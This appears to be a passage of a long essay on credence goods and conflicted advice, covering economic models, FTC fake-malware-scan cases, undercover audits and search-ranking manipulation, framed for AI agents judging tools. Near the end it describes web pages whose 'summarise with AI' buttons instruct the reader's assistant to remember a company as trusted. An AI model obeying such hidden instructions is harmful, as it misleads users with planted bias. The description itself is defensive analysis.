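An owner who pays for a repair may never learn whether she needed it. Darby and Karni named such purchases *credence goods* in 1973, with repair services as their typical example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought the scattered research together in one model, in which a customer has either a minor or a major problem and only the expert can tell which. The expensive treatment fixes both, while the cheap one fixes only the minor problem.

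The expert can cheat by *overtreatment*, doing the expensive job when the cheap one would have worked, such as rebuilding a machine to remove one unwanted browser add-on. *Undertreatment* is doing a cheap job that leaves a major problem in place. *Overcharging* is doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one. Where customers can't see the work, overcharging is more profitable than overtreatment because the expert avoids the cost of the expensive job. Customers often can't see the work in software repair, and it costs an operator almost nothing to have a program display a progress bar and a message that a threat has been removed.

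Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can remove these temptations without a regulator. Their result requires customers who are alike and who stay with the expert that diagnosed them. It also requires at least one of two protections: *liability*, which stops the expert from giving the cheap treatment for a major problem, or *verifiability*, which stops the expert from charging for work it hasn't done.

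When customers can verify which job was done, the right prices remove a firm's reason to lie about which job they need. Suppose removing a file costs the firm $20 and rebuilding a machine costs it $200. At prices of $50 and $300, it earns $30 on the first job and $100 on the second, so it will recommend a rebuild every time. At $80 and $260, it earns $60 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers who know the firm's costs can see this from the price list and will go elsewhere if the prices reward lying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that it is a very strong assumption that customers know these costs, but they see something like equal margins in garages that charge one hourly rate for all work.

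The free scanner's operator can't meet this condition by adjusting its repair prices, because it earns nothing when the scan finds no problem. Any profit on repairs makes reporting a problem more profitable than reporting a clean result. To make the two equally profitable, the operator would have to make its money on the scan and do the repairs at cost.

Proof that a seller did the work doesn't always show that the work was needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced part. The part shows that the mechanic replaced it and, to someone who can read the wear on it, whether it needed replacing. An agent could ask the scanner for the file it removed and have another service examine it. That would be easier than finding an expert on worn brake discs, and it protects against both overtreatment and overcharging.

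Liability on its own leads to a single price for both treatments. Since the customer pays the same either way, the expert gains nothing by exaggerating and will use the cheapest treatment that works. A flat subscription that covers any clean-up would put a scanner's operator in this position. Taylor's model, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss, is closer to the scanner case because the owner can't tell whether the item is healthy or diseased. Experts in that model also charge a fixed price that works like insurance, but owners then skimp on maintenance, much as a shop owner with free clean-ups might stop installing updates.

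But liability is meant to prevent undertreatment, and the wrong kind of guarantee could make false alarms more common. An operator that sells repairs one at a time already has a reason to raise an alarm when in doubt, and having to compensate owners for infections it misses would give it a second. A refund whenever an independent check finds no infection would discourage false alarms.

Separating the diagnosis from the sale is more direct. When doctors and pharmacies are kept apart, for example, doctors earn nothing from the drugs they prescribe. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) finds that when customers' payments can depend only on their own report of how a treatment went, the best possible outcome is always attainable if one party diagnoses and another treats.

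The usual objection to separating diagnosis from repair is that it costs more. Darby and Karni observed that it is easier to repair a transmission while it is open than to put it back together and go elsewhere. That objection is much weaker for software, because a second firm can scan the same machine without taking it apart. But the separation is easy to undo. If the firm that runs the scan earns a commission for sending customers to a particular repair firm, it again has a stake in the repair.

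### Customers who might walk away

Even without these protections, the risk of losing the customer limits cheating. Darby and Karni argue that the more work a firm prescribes, the more likely the customer is to go elsewhere, so the firm cheats only as long as doing so raises its profit. This limit disappears when an agent accepts every recommendation, but sometimes getting a second quote restores it. Other customers also benefit if the tool's operator can't tell which agents will check.

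The threat of customers leaving can even produce honest specialists. In a model by Wolinsky that Dulleck and Kerschbamer reconstruct, some firms do only minor repairs and price major ones so high that customers go elsewhere. These firms have no reason to exaggerate a minor problem because the customer would take a major one to another firm. This requires diagnosis to be cheap compared with what an honest diagnosis saves. If a major repair costs $180 more than a minor one and two thirds of problems are minor, a diagnosis has to cost less than $120. A scan easily meets that condition, so a scanner that sells only small fixes and refers everything else to other firms is more credible than one that sells every kind of fix.

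A seller with market power may instead give honest advice to only some customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that when customers differ in how likely they are to need the major treatment, a monopolist does best by offering two price lists. Customers who choose the first get a serious diagnosis and the right treatment. Those who choose the second get the major treatment at a bargain price, whether they need it or not. A tool with a careful paid version and a free version that always recommends the same upgrade would be much like this.

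### Expertise, reputation and repeat custom

Agents have good reason to listen to commercial operators. A firm that cleans infected machines all day sees more malware than its customers do, and it loses a repair sale whenever it misses an infection. Repair income can also pay for better detection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention research on customers who get their diagnosis from an expert and then buy the treatment from a discounter. If every agent did that, firms would have less reason to diagnose carefully.

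Operators also want customers to come back. Suppose a false alarm earns an operator $200, and a customer who catches it will leave. If customers catch half of false alarms, the operator is better off being honest as long as each customer's future business is worth more than $400. But credence goods are, by definition, hard to judge even after buying them. If customers catch only 5%, the future business has to be worth more than $4,000, which is a lot to expect from a small online shop.

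A seller's reputation also suffers more from missed problems than from false alarms. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the customer discovers a mistake in only one case out of four, when she has the major problem and gets the cheap treatment. A missed infection may take down the website, and the owner will blame the scanner. After a false alarm, the website works just as it would after a successful repair, and she may well leave a five-star review. Concern for reputation could therefore lead even a well-meaning operator to raise more alarms.

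Reputation is an even weaker check when the customers are agents. An agent that keeps no record of earlier tasks can't remember which tools misled it, and an operator with a bad name can publish the same tool under another one. Pooling records across agents would strengthen the check. If a directory dropped any tool caught inventing problems, an operator with 1,000 customers worth $100 each would stand to lose $100,000. A false alarm that brought in $200 would then be unprofitable once the chance of getting caught passed 0.2%.

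### Telling the listener about the conflict

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to make the seller disclose its interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with 147 students, who acted as advisers or estimators of the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion and guessed the value, earning up to $5 for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimate was too high, and half of the estimators they advised read a notice saying so in large bold type.

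| What advisers earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error | Estimator's pay per jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, no notice | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, with notice | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

The notice made estimators somewhat more sceptical. The gap between the advice and their estimates grew by about $2.50, though this could have been chance, while the advice itself rose by $4.00. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners, and that a warning may make exaggeration feel fair.

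One flaw in the coin experiment is that people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The loss in estimators' pay also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Cain's doctoral dissertation therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Estimators got detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, which gave advisers a reputation to protect.

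The result was much the same. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 on average when they kept it hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting, although their private estimates were about $203,000 and $204,000. Estimators discounted the advice by about $26,000 on average with disclosure and $11,000 without it, but the larger discount did not make up for the extra exaggeration. They earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. Learning the true prices in the later rounds didn't noticeably help, though there were only two rounds of feedback.

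Warnings can also fail because people anchor on a number they have seen. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down did not significantly change how much it influenced them.

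Cain suggests that disclosure should help listeners who know how much to discount a seller's advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, though it can be harmful in other cases. For an agent, knowing that an operator sells repairs is therefore less useful than knowing the tool's false-alarm rate, which it can use to calculate the discount.

Researchers have since disagreed about how far the coin-jar result extends. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested a version in which advisers had reputations to protect. They still warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm. They reply that disclosure works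 best in laboratories that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point matters for tools because, if an operator's alarming wording simply won a sales test, there may be no deliberate lie for a notice to expose.

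## Sellers who diagnose: case files and undercover experiments

From at least 2009 until late 2016, the American office-supply chain Office Depot offered customers a free check-up for their computers. Its shops used PC Health Check, a program from Support.com, which also did the repairs that the shops sold based on the results. In March 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused both companies of tricking customers into buying repairs by claiming that the program had found signs of malware. Office Depot paid $25 million and Support.com paid $10 million to settle. Office Depot did not admit wrongdoing, as HeraldNet notes in *How a major tech retailer allegedly exploited hacking fears*, so what follows about the program is largely the FTC's account.

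### Four boxes and a scan

According to the complaint, a shop employee installed the program in front of the customer and asked about four problems: frequent pop-ups, a recent slowdown, virus warnings and frequent crashes. The program then appeared to scan the computer. If the employee had ticked the box for any of these problems, the program reported malware symptoms, whatever the scan found. A button then led to a description of the recommended repairs. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, in *An estimated 14,000 Washingtonians paid for repair services*, put the typical price at $150 to $200. Office Depot paid the state a further $900,000.

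The ticks had some value as evidence, since an infected computer is more likely than a healthy one to be slow or show pop-ups. But the customer already knew about the pop-ups, and the program presented the customer's own answers as scan results. An agent could be misled in the same way by any tool that takes symptoms as input. Suppose the shop owner's agent calls a scanner because her website is slow, enters "slow" in the request and gets back "malware symptoms found". If the agent raises its estimate of the chance of infection once for the slowness and again for the result, it counts the same evidence twice.

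The court file contains one page of the program's output. The FTC's *Office Depot PC Support Agent Report* (2019) shows the result for a computer checked on 24 September 2015. The overall rating is "POOR", with one critical problem unsolved and a phone number to call for repairs. Under security, the page lists "Malware Symptoms Found", but the next line gives the result of the "Quick Malware Scan" as "Optimal". The antivirus, antispyware and firewall lines are also "Optimal".

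In 2012 an employee of OfficeMax, which merged with Office Depot the following year, told managers that the program reported malware symptoms on computers with nothing wrong with them, and objected to "being TRICKED into lying" to customers. Another employee warned in 2014 that independent scans found no problems, according to *Office Depot and Supportcom to pay 35 million to settle charges*, a report posted on FreeLists. The FTC alleges that the company responded by telling shops to keep running the program and to turn at least half of all runs into sales. Shops could hardly meet that target unless the program found something wrong in at least half of its runs. The company also paid extra commission to staff who met their weekly targets.

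The company suspended the program after KIRO, a Seattle television station, tested it in November 2016. According to FOSS Force, reporters took new computers that had never been online to Office Depot shops and said they were running a little slow. In four of six cases, staff said the computer was infected and needed a repair costing up to $180. The security firm IOActive examined the supposedly infected machines and found no malware or symptoms of it. Six visits are too few to estimate a rate, but Office Depot said it did about 6,000 free checks a week, according to The Next Web's *Office Depot caught recommending costly bogus computer repairs* (2016).

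The FTC later sent out 541,247 refund cheques averaging $63.35. An earlier penalty had apparently not deterred Support.com. *Office Depot Caught Scamming Customers with Unnecessary Malware Cleaning Charges*, published by eTeknix, reports that the company agreed in 2013 to pay $8.5 million over similar claims about its malware scans.

### Real findings as false proof

In March 2024 the FTC alleged that Restoro and Reimage, two Cyprus-based companies without shops, used fake Microsoft Windows pop-ups to warn people of viruses and urge them to run a free scan. The scan typically reported serious problems, and software to fix them cost $27 to $58. Buyers then had to phone a number to "activate" the software. A telemarketer told them that the software couldn't fix everything and offered a technician for another $199 to $499.

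FTC investigators bought Restoro and Reimage software four times, using a computer that had antivirus software and no performance or security problems. Courthouse News' *FTC targets online computer repair tool scams Restoro and Reimage* says that a Restoro scan in June 2022 found 552 issues, and a Reimage scan of the same machine five weeks later found 1,244. The issues included junk files, crashed programs and "broken registry issues".

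Many of those issues may have been real but trivial, because any computer in regular use collects junk files. The undercover purchases show how easily a seller can compile an alarming list of such findings about a computer that works properly.

On the phone, the sales staff used genuine records as false proof. They opened Event Viewer, the log built into Windows, and pointed to errors and warnings that usually record routine events such as a mistyped password. They also showed customers results from VirusTotal, an online malware repository, and passed them off as infections on the customer's computer, as 404 Media reported in *FTC Goes Undercover Against Fake Antivirus Companies*. According to SecurityWeek, those results came from other people's computers. An agent that checked only whether the malware existed, and not whether it was on the customer's computer, would have confirmed the false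 claim.

The companies agreed to pay $26 million, and in March 2025 the FTC sent 736,375 refunds to their customers. Three months later it sued Paddle, which had processed more than $37 million in card payments for the companies. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes warning signs that an outsider could have found. Before Paddle took the business on in 2020, one of its employees had found forum posts complaining that Reimage reported malware on computers where Microsoft found nothing wrong.

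Paddle could also see how many customers disputed their payments. Its own accounts were at risk if disputes exceeded 1% of transactions in a month, and disputes on one Reimage account averaged more than 3% in the first half of 2022. The card networks couldn't see this figure because Paddle pooled the payments of thousands of sellers. The complaint also describes PC Vark, a seller with a nearly identical scheme, which opened at least nine further accounts with Paddle under various names. Anyone who keeps records on sellers, as a tool directory might, would therefore need to link each operator's accounts.

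### How often sellers cheat

Case files can't show how common inflated alarms are, because regulators sue companies they already suspect. To measure this, economists pose as ordinary customers, visit many sellers with a problem whose correct solution they know, and count how many sellers recommend or charge for more than the customer needs.

The experiment closest to the Office Depot case involved computer repair shops. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter compared what shops charged customers who said insurance would cover the bill with what they charged everyone else. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and overstated their working time. A tool operator might similarly overcharge an agent that spends someone else's money.

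Taxi rides allow an unusually exact test, because researchers can check the route against a satellite log and the fare against the official tariff. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes a study in which researchers took 348 rides in Athens in groups of three. One passenger posed as a local, one as a Greek from out of town and one as a foreigner, and all three made the same trip within minutes. Drivers took longer detours with both kinds of stranger than with locals. They overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greeks on 6%, presumably because they expected foreigners not to know the tariff.

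Results from one city may not hold in another. Bindra and Pearce (2022), in *The effect of priming on fraud*, sent 40 testers on 600 rides in Vienna, posing as foreigners who didn't know the way. Drivers took no detours on average, but fares were about 44% higher than they should have been because drivers added charges that didn't apply.

How dishonest garages look depends on what researchers count. When the German Automobile Association tested 134 garages, 4.5% charged for a repair they hadn't done. Kerschbamer and Sutter, who report this figure, also cite an estimate that half of all car repairs in the United States are unnecessary. The two figures are compatible because the German one leaves out unnecessary repairs that garages did carry out. According to Bindra and Pearce, Schneider found in another undercover test that unnecessary and insufficient repairs were both widespread.

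The dentist experiments are the closest parallel to a scanner that flags a sound machine. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient with the same X-ray to 180 dentists in Switzerland. He had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth, which should not be filled according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended treatment, at an average cost of about $550. They each proposed one to six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

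For *Overdiagnosis of dental caries in South Korea*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited 58 young adults in whom two experienced dentists had found no decay that needed treatment. The participants visited 196 clinics, said they had no symptoms and asked for a check-up. Only 65 clinics found no decay, while 41 diagnosed it in five or more teeth.

| Sellers tested | What counted as cheating or overdiagnosis | Share of visits without it |
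|---|---|---|
| 134 German garages | Charging for a repair not done | 95.5% |
| Athens taxis, Greek passengers | Charging more than the tariff | 94% |
| Athens taxis, foreign passengers | Charging more than the tariff | 77% |
| 180 Swiss dentists | Recommending an unnecessary filling | 72% |
| 196 South Korean clinics | Finding decay in sound teeth | 33% |

These rates include honest mistakes. The South Korean screening accepted patients with white spots, an early loss of mineral that a cautious dentist might call decay. The patients also refused X-rays, which made the diagnosis harder. None of the dentists found decay in the lower front teeth, while about a third found it in each upper second molar. If they had simply been inventing cavities, the pattern would probably have been less regular.

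Still, the rates are high enough to change what an agent should do. If the shop owner's scanner raised alarms on 28% of sound machines, and honest error accounted for 5%, its operator would be turning about 24% of its clean results into alarms. In the earlier example, an alarm stopped justifying the $300 repair at roughly that share. At the South Korean rate of 67%, the share would be about 65%.

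### What makes sellers more honest

An experiment by Lu in Chinese hospitals, described by Gottschalk and colleagues, comes close to isolating the effect of profiting from a sale. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors received a share of the drug sales. In the Swiss study, dentists with free appointments were more likely to recommend unnecessary fillings. Each extra day's wait for the next appointment lowered the chance of such a recommendation by more than one percentage point. An operator that sells automated repairs is never fully booked, so it would lack this restraint.

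It's less clear whether customers can protect themselves by sounding informed. Chinese doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of test patients with flu-like symptoms, but to only 39% of those who showed they knew about inappropriate use. The Swiss patient told some dentists that he had also sent his X-ray to an online service for a diagnosis, but this made no significant difference. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that a general fact about antibiotics can help any patient with flu, whereas the Swiss patient needed to know about his own teeth. An agent that mentions a second scanner may likewise achieve little if it can't say what is wrong with the machine.

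Appealing to a seller's conscience can backfire. Some of the Vienna passengers told the driver about a study in which around 80% of taxi drivers had behaved honestly. They paid 5.5% more than passengers who didn't mention it. Bindra and Pearce suggest that the remark may have changed how likely drivers thought they were to get caught.

Laboratory experiments also cast doubt on one of the protections recommended in credence-good theory. In a simulated market with 936 participants, described by Kerschbamer and Sutter, some sellers had to provide a treatment that worked, while others could charge only for the treatment they had provided. Buyers and sellers achieved 84% of the possible gains under the first rule, 16% under the second and 18% with neither, although in theory either rule should have been enough. This is a reason to prefer a tool whose operator guarantees that a repair works over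 one that only logs that the repair was done, but a guarantee doesn't prevent unnecessary repairs.

A follow-up experiment may explain the result. Fewer than a quarter of its 128 participants were purely selfish. Some cared about customers and treated them well even without rules, while others were spiteful or competitive and cheated even when it earned them nothing. Many of the honest taxi rides in Athens probably depended on drivers who cared about their passengers, since a driver who overcharged kept all the extra money and was unlikely to meet the passenger again.

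These rates may not apply to software, where a single operator's choice can affect hundreds of thousands of customers. Each Athens driver decided for himself whether to cheat, but with PC Health Check that decision was built into the program for every shop. Employees who objected couldn't change what the program reported, and an agent that calls a tool directly has no employee to tell it to ignore the result. A 28% rate among dentists therefore doesn't mean that a given tool raises false alarms 28% of the time. The rate might be close to 0% for most tools and close to 100% for a few.

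### What an agent could have caught

An agent that received the September 2015 PC Health Check report could have found the contradiction on its own, since the headline claimed malware symptoms but the malware scan was clean. It could also have noticed that the report named no infected file. With Restoro and Reimage, it should have checked the categories behind the total of 552 issues, since junk files don't call for a technician. It could have recognised the Event Viewer entries as routine if it knew what such logs normally contain.

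But a more careful operator could easily avoid these signs. If Support.com had deleted the line about the malware scan, the report would have been consistent. Some of the signs also appear in honest reports, because a scanner that finds a real infection may print the same phone number. The signs are therefore a good reason for suspicion, but their absence is only weak evidence that the operator is honest.

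The report alone couldn't have shown that the scan had no effect on the result. To check, an agent could have run the program twice on the same computer, once with a symptom box ticked and once with none, even without knowing whether the computer was infected. Different results wouldn't be proof, because a legitimate scanner might search more thoroughly when a customer reports symptoms. But if the report from the run with the box ticked added an alarm but no new file or log entry, the tick probably caused the alarm.

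Measuring how often a tool raises false alarms requires cases whose condition is already known, such as KIRO's new computers or the FTC's test machine. KIRO's reporters also said the computers were slow, which matched one of the four boxes. If they had reported no symptoms, PC Health Check might have passed every machine, and the test would not have exposed its false alarms. A known-clean test should copy the way customers use the tool, including the problems they report.

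The number of tests matters too. If a tool raised false alarms on 67% of clean machines, as the South Korean dentists did with patients, testing three clean machines would expose at least one false alarm 96% of the time. At the Swiss rate of 28%, three machines would do so only 63% of the time, and it would take ten to reach 95%. The machines have to be different, because a tool that correctly finds one computer clean will probably do so again. They should also look ordinary, since an operator could program its tool to recognise an empty test machine and raise no false alarms on it.

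Testing a tool on a clean machine can't show whether it misses real infections. Gottschalk and colleagues didn't test whether dentists overlook serious decay, because leaving a patient untreated would have been unethical. But infecting a spare computer that is cut off from the network harms nobody, so testers can try a tool on both clean and infected machines.

An agent can also check a repair by running the original scanner again once the operator says the job is done. If it still reports a problem, either the repair failed or the alarm was false, and the owner has grounds to ask for her money back. According to ExpertClick (2019), the complaint alleges that Office Depot told its shops never to run PC Health Check on a computer they had repaired, because it would still report malware.

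## Search rankings, affiliate reviews and AI answers

Support.com and Restoro used scans by their own programs to sell repairs. Sellers can also influence tools they don't own, and web search is the oldest example. If the shop owner asks her agent which malware scanner to buy, the agent will probably call a search engine. The search engine's operator doesn't care which scanner she picks, but the publishers of the pages it returns often do, and they have competed for the top results since the 1990s.

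### Why sellers want to rank

*Search engine optimisation* (SEO) means changing a page, or the links that lead to it, so that search engines rank it higher. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use SEO to some degree. Much of it is harmless. A clear heading, for example, helps people find good pages as well as bad ones. But the paper also cites a study of medical websites in which readers saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages. A high rank may therefore partly reflect the effort put into SEO.

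Many product reviewers earn money from affiliate links, so their income depends on how many readers they attract. A high search ranking brings more readers and makes them more trusting, since people who trust a search engine tend to trust the pages it ranks at the top. Bevendorff and colleagues argue that this leads affiliates to work on their rankings instead of their reviews.

An affiliate doesn't necessarily favour one product over another. Amazon's programme was about ten times as common in the study as any other, and a reviewer who links every product to Amazon earns something whichever one the reader buys. This reviewer is like the seller in Wolitzky's lecture who makes the same profit on two goods and so can believably say which is better. An agent might therefore give more weight to "scanner A is better than scanner B" than to "every small shop needs a scanner". But that seller already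 knew which good was better, while a reviewer has to pay for testing to find out and earns the same commission without it.

Search engine operators have interests of their own. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which described the prototype of Google, Brin and Page (1998) wrote that they expected engines funded by adverts to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for cellular phones, their prototype put a study of how phones distract drivers near the top, and they thought an engine that sold phone adverts would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advert linked to that search, which it wouldn't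 have needed on a better engine.

Brin and Page worried most about hidden bias. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of "friendly" companies and lower those of their competitors, and even experts would find this hard to detect. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic. Google later became an advertising business. Their warning was a prediction based on incentives and supported by a few anecdotes. The better measurements since then concern the publishers of pages more than the operators of search engines.

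### A year of searches for the best product

Bevendorff and colleagues ran 7,392 searches of the form "best [product]", from "best headphones" to rarer ones such as "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results for each search in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, and analysed 6.6 million results in all.

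To see how much the search engines' results differed from the web at large, the researchers also examined ClueWeb22, a large collection of popular web pages. They ran the same searches on it with ChatNoir, a simple research engine that ranks pages by their text. They counted a page as an affiliate page if at least one of its links matched the patterns of any of nine large affiliate networks.

| Source of the pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like product reviews |
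|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |

According to the paper's abstract, "the majority of all search results" contain affiliate marketing, but by these counts 29% to 42% do. The claim may be true of the results that are reviews.

The jump from 2.35% to 29% overstates the effect of optimisation. Someone who searches for the best headphones wants reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links, so even ChatNoir reached 18%. Google and Bing were also better than ChatNoir at finding reviews. If the share of affiliate pages had risen only in proportion to the share of reviews, it would have been about 25% for Google and 27% for Bing. By this rough measure, better retrieval of reviews explains more than half of the gap between Google and ChatNoir, but only about two fifths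 of the gap between Bing and ChatNoir.

Pages near the top of the search results had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and average number of links. These pages were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive. The correlation can be this strong because it compares averages for 20 positions, each taken over a huge number of pages. Bevendorff and colleagues stress that it doesn't allow conclusions about any individual page, so an agent shouldn't dismiss a review merely because it ranks first.

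One of their measures of text quality was the number of different words on a page divided by the total number of words. Reviews with affiliate links scored lowest, and pages that were neither reviews nor affiliate pages scored highest. This is weaker evidence of lower quality than the researchers suggest when they call it a strong indicator. The ratio falls as any text gets longer, and a careful comparison of ten malware scanners would repeat "scanner", "price" and "detection" throughout. They also didn't test whether the recommended products were any good.

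Their sorting of the most common websites by hand is more informative. Among those in Google's results, they found only one that specialised in serious product tests. Another 14 were magazines or newspapers that also ran reviews, seven were "review farms" that mass-produce superficial lists, and four were plain spam. Bing had 14 spam sites and DuckDuckGo 19. The two researchers who did the sorting disagreed about roughly a quarter of the sites, often over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm. An agent that sees only the text of one page has even less information than they had.

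Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking system during the study. Several spam sites disappeared entirely after the two most effective changes, in August and September 2022. But affiliate pages slowly climbed back between updates, and Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the benefits were noticeable but mostly short-lived. Still, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. In the last two collections, the tendency of affiliate links to cluster at the top of the results had weakened by about two thirds. Bing's most link-heavy pages also lost many of their links, but the vocabulary of the results became less varied on every search engine.

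This back-and-forth limits what an agent can learn from a search tool's track record. An agent that tests the tool in the week after an update would see cleaner results than it may get two months later. A website's history can also mislead. Some spam sites began as seemingly genuine review sites and later switched to lists copied from Amazon, and the researchers think others had changed owners or been hijacked.

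### Renting a good name

Magazines were the most common type of newcomer among the 30 most frequent sites. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a hint that adding a low-quality review section can be lucrative for a respectable publication. Outside companies can also profit by placing their reviews on a newspaper's website, where the reviews rank higher than they would on the companies' own sites.

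Google introduced a policy against this in March 2024 and widened it that November. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines the offence as publishing third-party pages on a site to exploit the host's standing in search rankings. Some third-party content is allowed, but Google doesn't simply accept a site's own account of how it produced the content. If a human reviewer at Google finds a violation, Google can demote the pages through a "manual action", and the site's owner can ask Google to reconsider.

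The policy concerns a page's relationship with its host, not the accuracy of its advice, so an outside firm's honest review could break it and a careless review by a newspaper's own staff could comply. The policy is still sound, because a newspaper's name makes a review more credible only if the newspaper applies its usual standards to it. If any company can rent the review section, the name is no longer evidence about the reviews.

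Publishers objected that Google was punishing them for an ordinary source of income. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that news organisations routinely earn money from sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships, and that a manual action could remove one of these from search almost overnight. Google also has a commercial interest, since it sells advertising to many of the companies that might otherwise pay publishers.

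The European Commission took up the complaint and opened an investigation on 13 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content", as quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* explains that the legal question is whether Google gives businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine and rankings. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, requires such access, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

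Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) noted that Google had offered concessions by May 2026. Since 30 August, Google's manual actions under the policy no longer demote sites for people searching from the EU, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that Google instead cuts the offending section off from its host's ranking signals. Google still warns in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that applying the law too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

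A Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and said that the Commission would monitor its replacement, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). He didn't announce that the case was closed. "Repeal" seems too strong, because a section that can't draw on its host's reputation loses the advantage that the policy was meant to remove. Outside the EU, Google still demotes such pages. The same search can therefore produce different reviews in Berlin and Boston, and an agent's results may depend on where its search tool sends the query from, which the user is unlikely to know.

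### Pages written for AI answers

An AI assistant that searches the web retrieves pages and writes its answer from a few of them. Publishers have responded with *generative engine optimisation*, the practice of writing and placing pages so that AI assistants use or cite them. A common form is the "best of" list in which a company ranks its own product alongside its competitors'.

*How Search Grounding Biased an LLM Against YouTube*, by the search optimisation agency DEJAN, describes how such lists may have shaped one answer. The author asked Claude for an easy way to host a webinar, and Claude recommended StreamYard, Livestorm, Zoom, Riverside and Zoho. When the author asked about YouTube, which is free, Claude said that sharing a screen would require separate software and suggested combining YouTube with StreamYard. Its sources included blogs by Livestorm and StreamYard, Zoho's pages and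 several lists of the best webinar software. When the author told Claude to use only official Google sources, it found that YouTube has a built-in button for screen sharing.

In a new session, the author asked Claude to describe each service from its own documentation, and YouTube fared much better. But the new request also told Claude to be even-handed, and the author admits this could explain some of the change. The original mistake could also have come from Claude's training, because YouTube lacked the feature for years. This is one person's experience with one model, and an agency that sells search optimisation benefits from the idea that web pages influence AI answers.

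Official documentation isn't neutral either, since YouTube has as much to gain from praising its own product as StreamYard does. But users can easily check whether a product has a screen-sharing button, and would soon be angry if the company had made it up, while it is much harder to check whether StreamYard is "best". An agent can therefore rely on a seller for facts about its own product while giving its ranking of competitors much less weight.

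Companies can also try to influence an assistant beyond a single answer. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that some had put "summarise with AI" buttons on their web pages that also sent the reader's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, this could affect its later answers to questions unrelated to the page. This is closer to prompt injection than a slanted list is, because the user didn't knowingly give the instruction.

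*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages ChatGPT retrieved or cited for 282 difficult research questions with those it passed over. Pages with concrete, evidence-like content did best. Heavy repetition of search terms, an old SEO trick, was associated with a lower chance of retrieval. Smooth prose was associated with a lower chance of both retrieval and citation.

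The analysis recorded whether a page contained statistics but not whether they were correct, so it doesn't show a preference for accurate evidence, and a seller can easily invent a percentage. The comparison also can't establish that the statistics caused the citations, because pages with many figures may have been more useful for the questions asked.

### When only one page covers a subject

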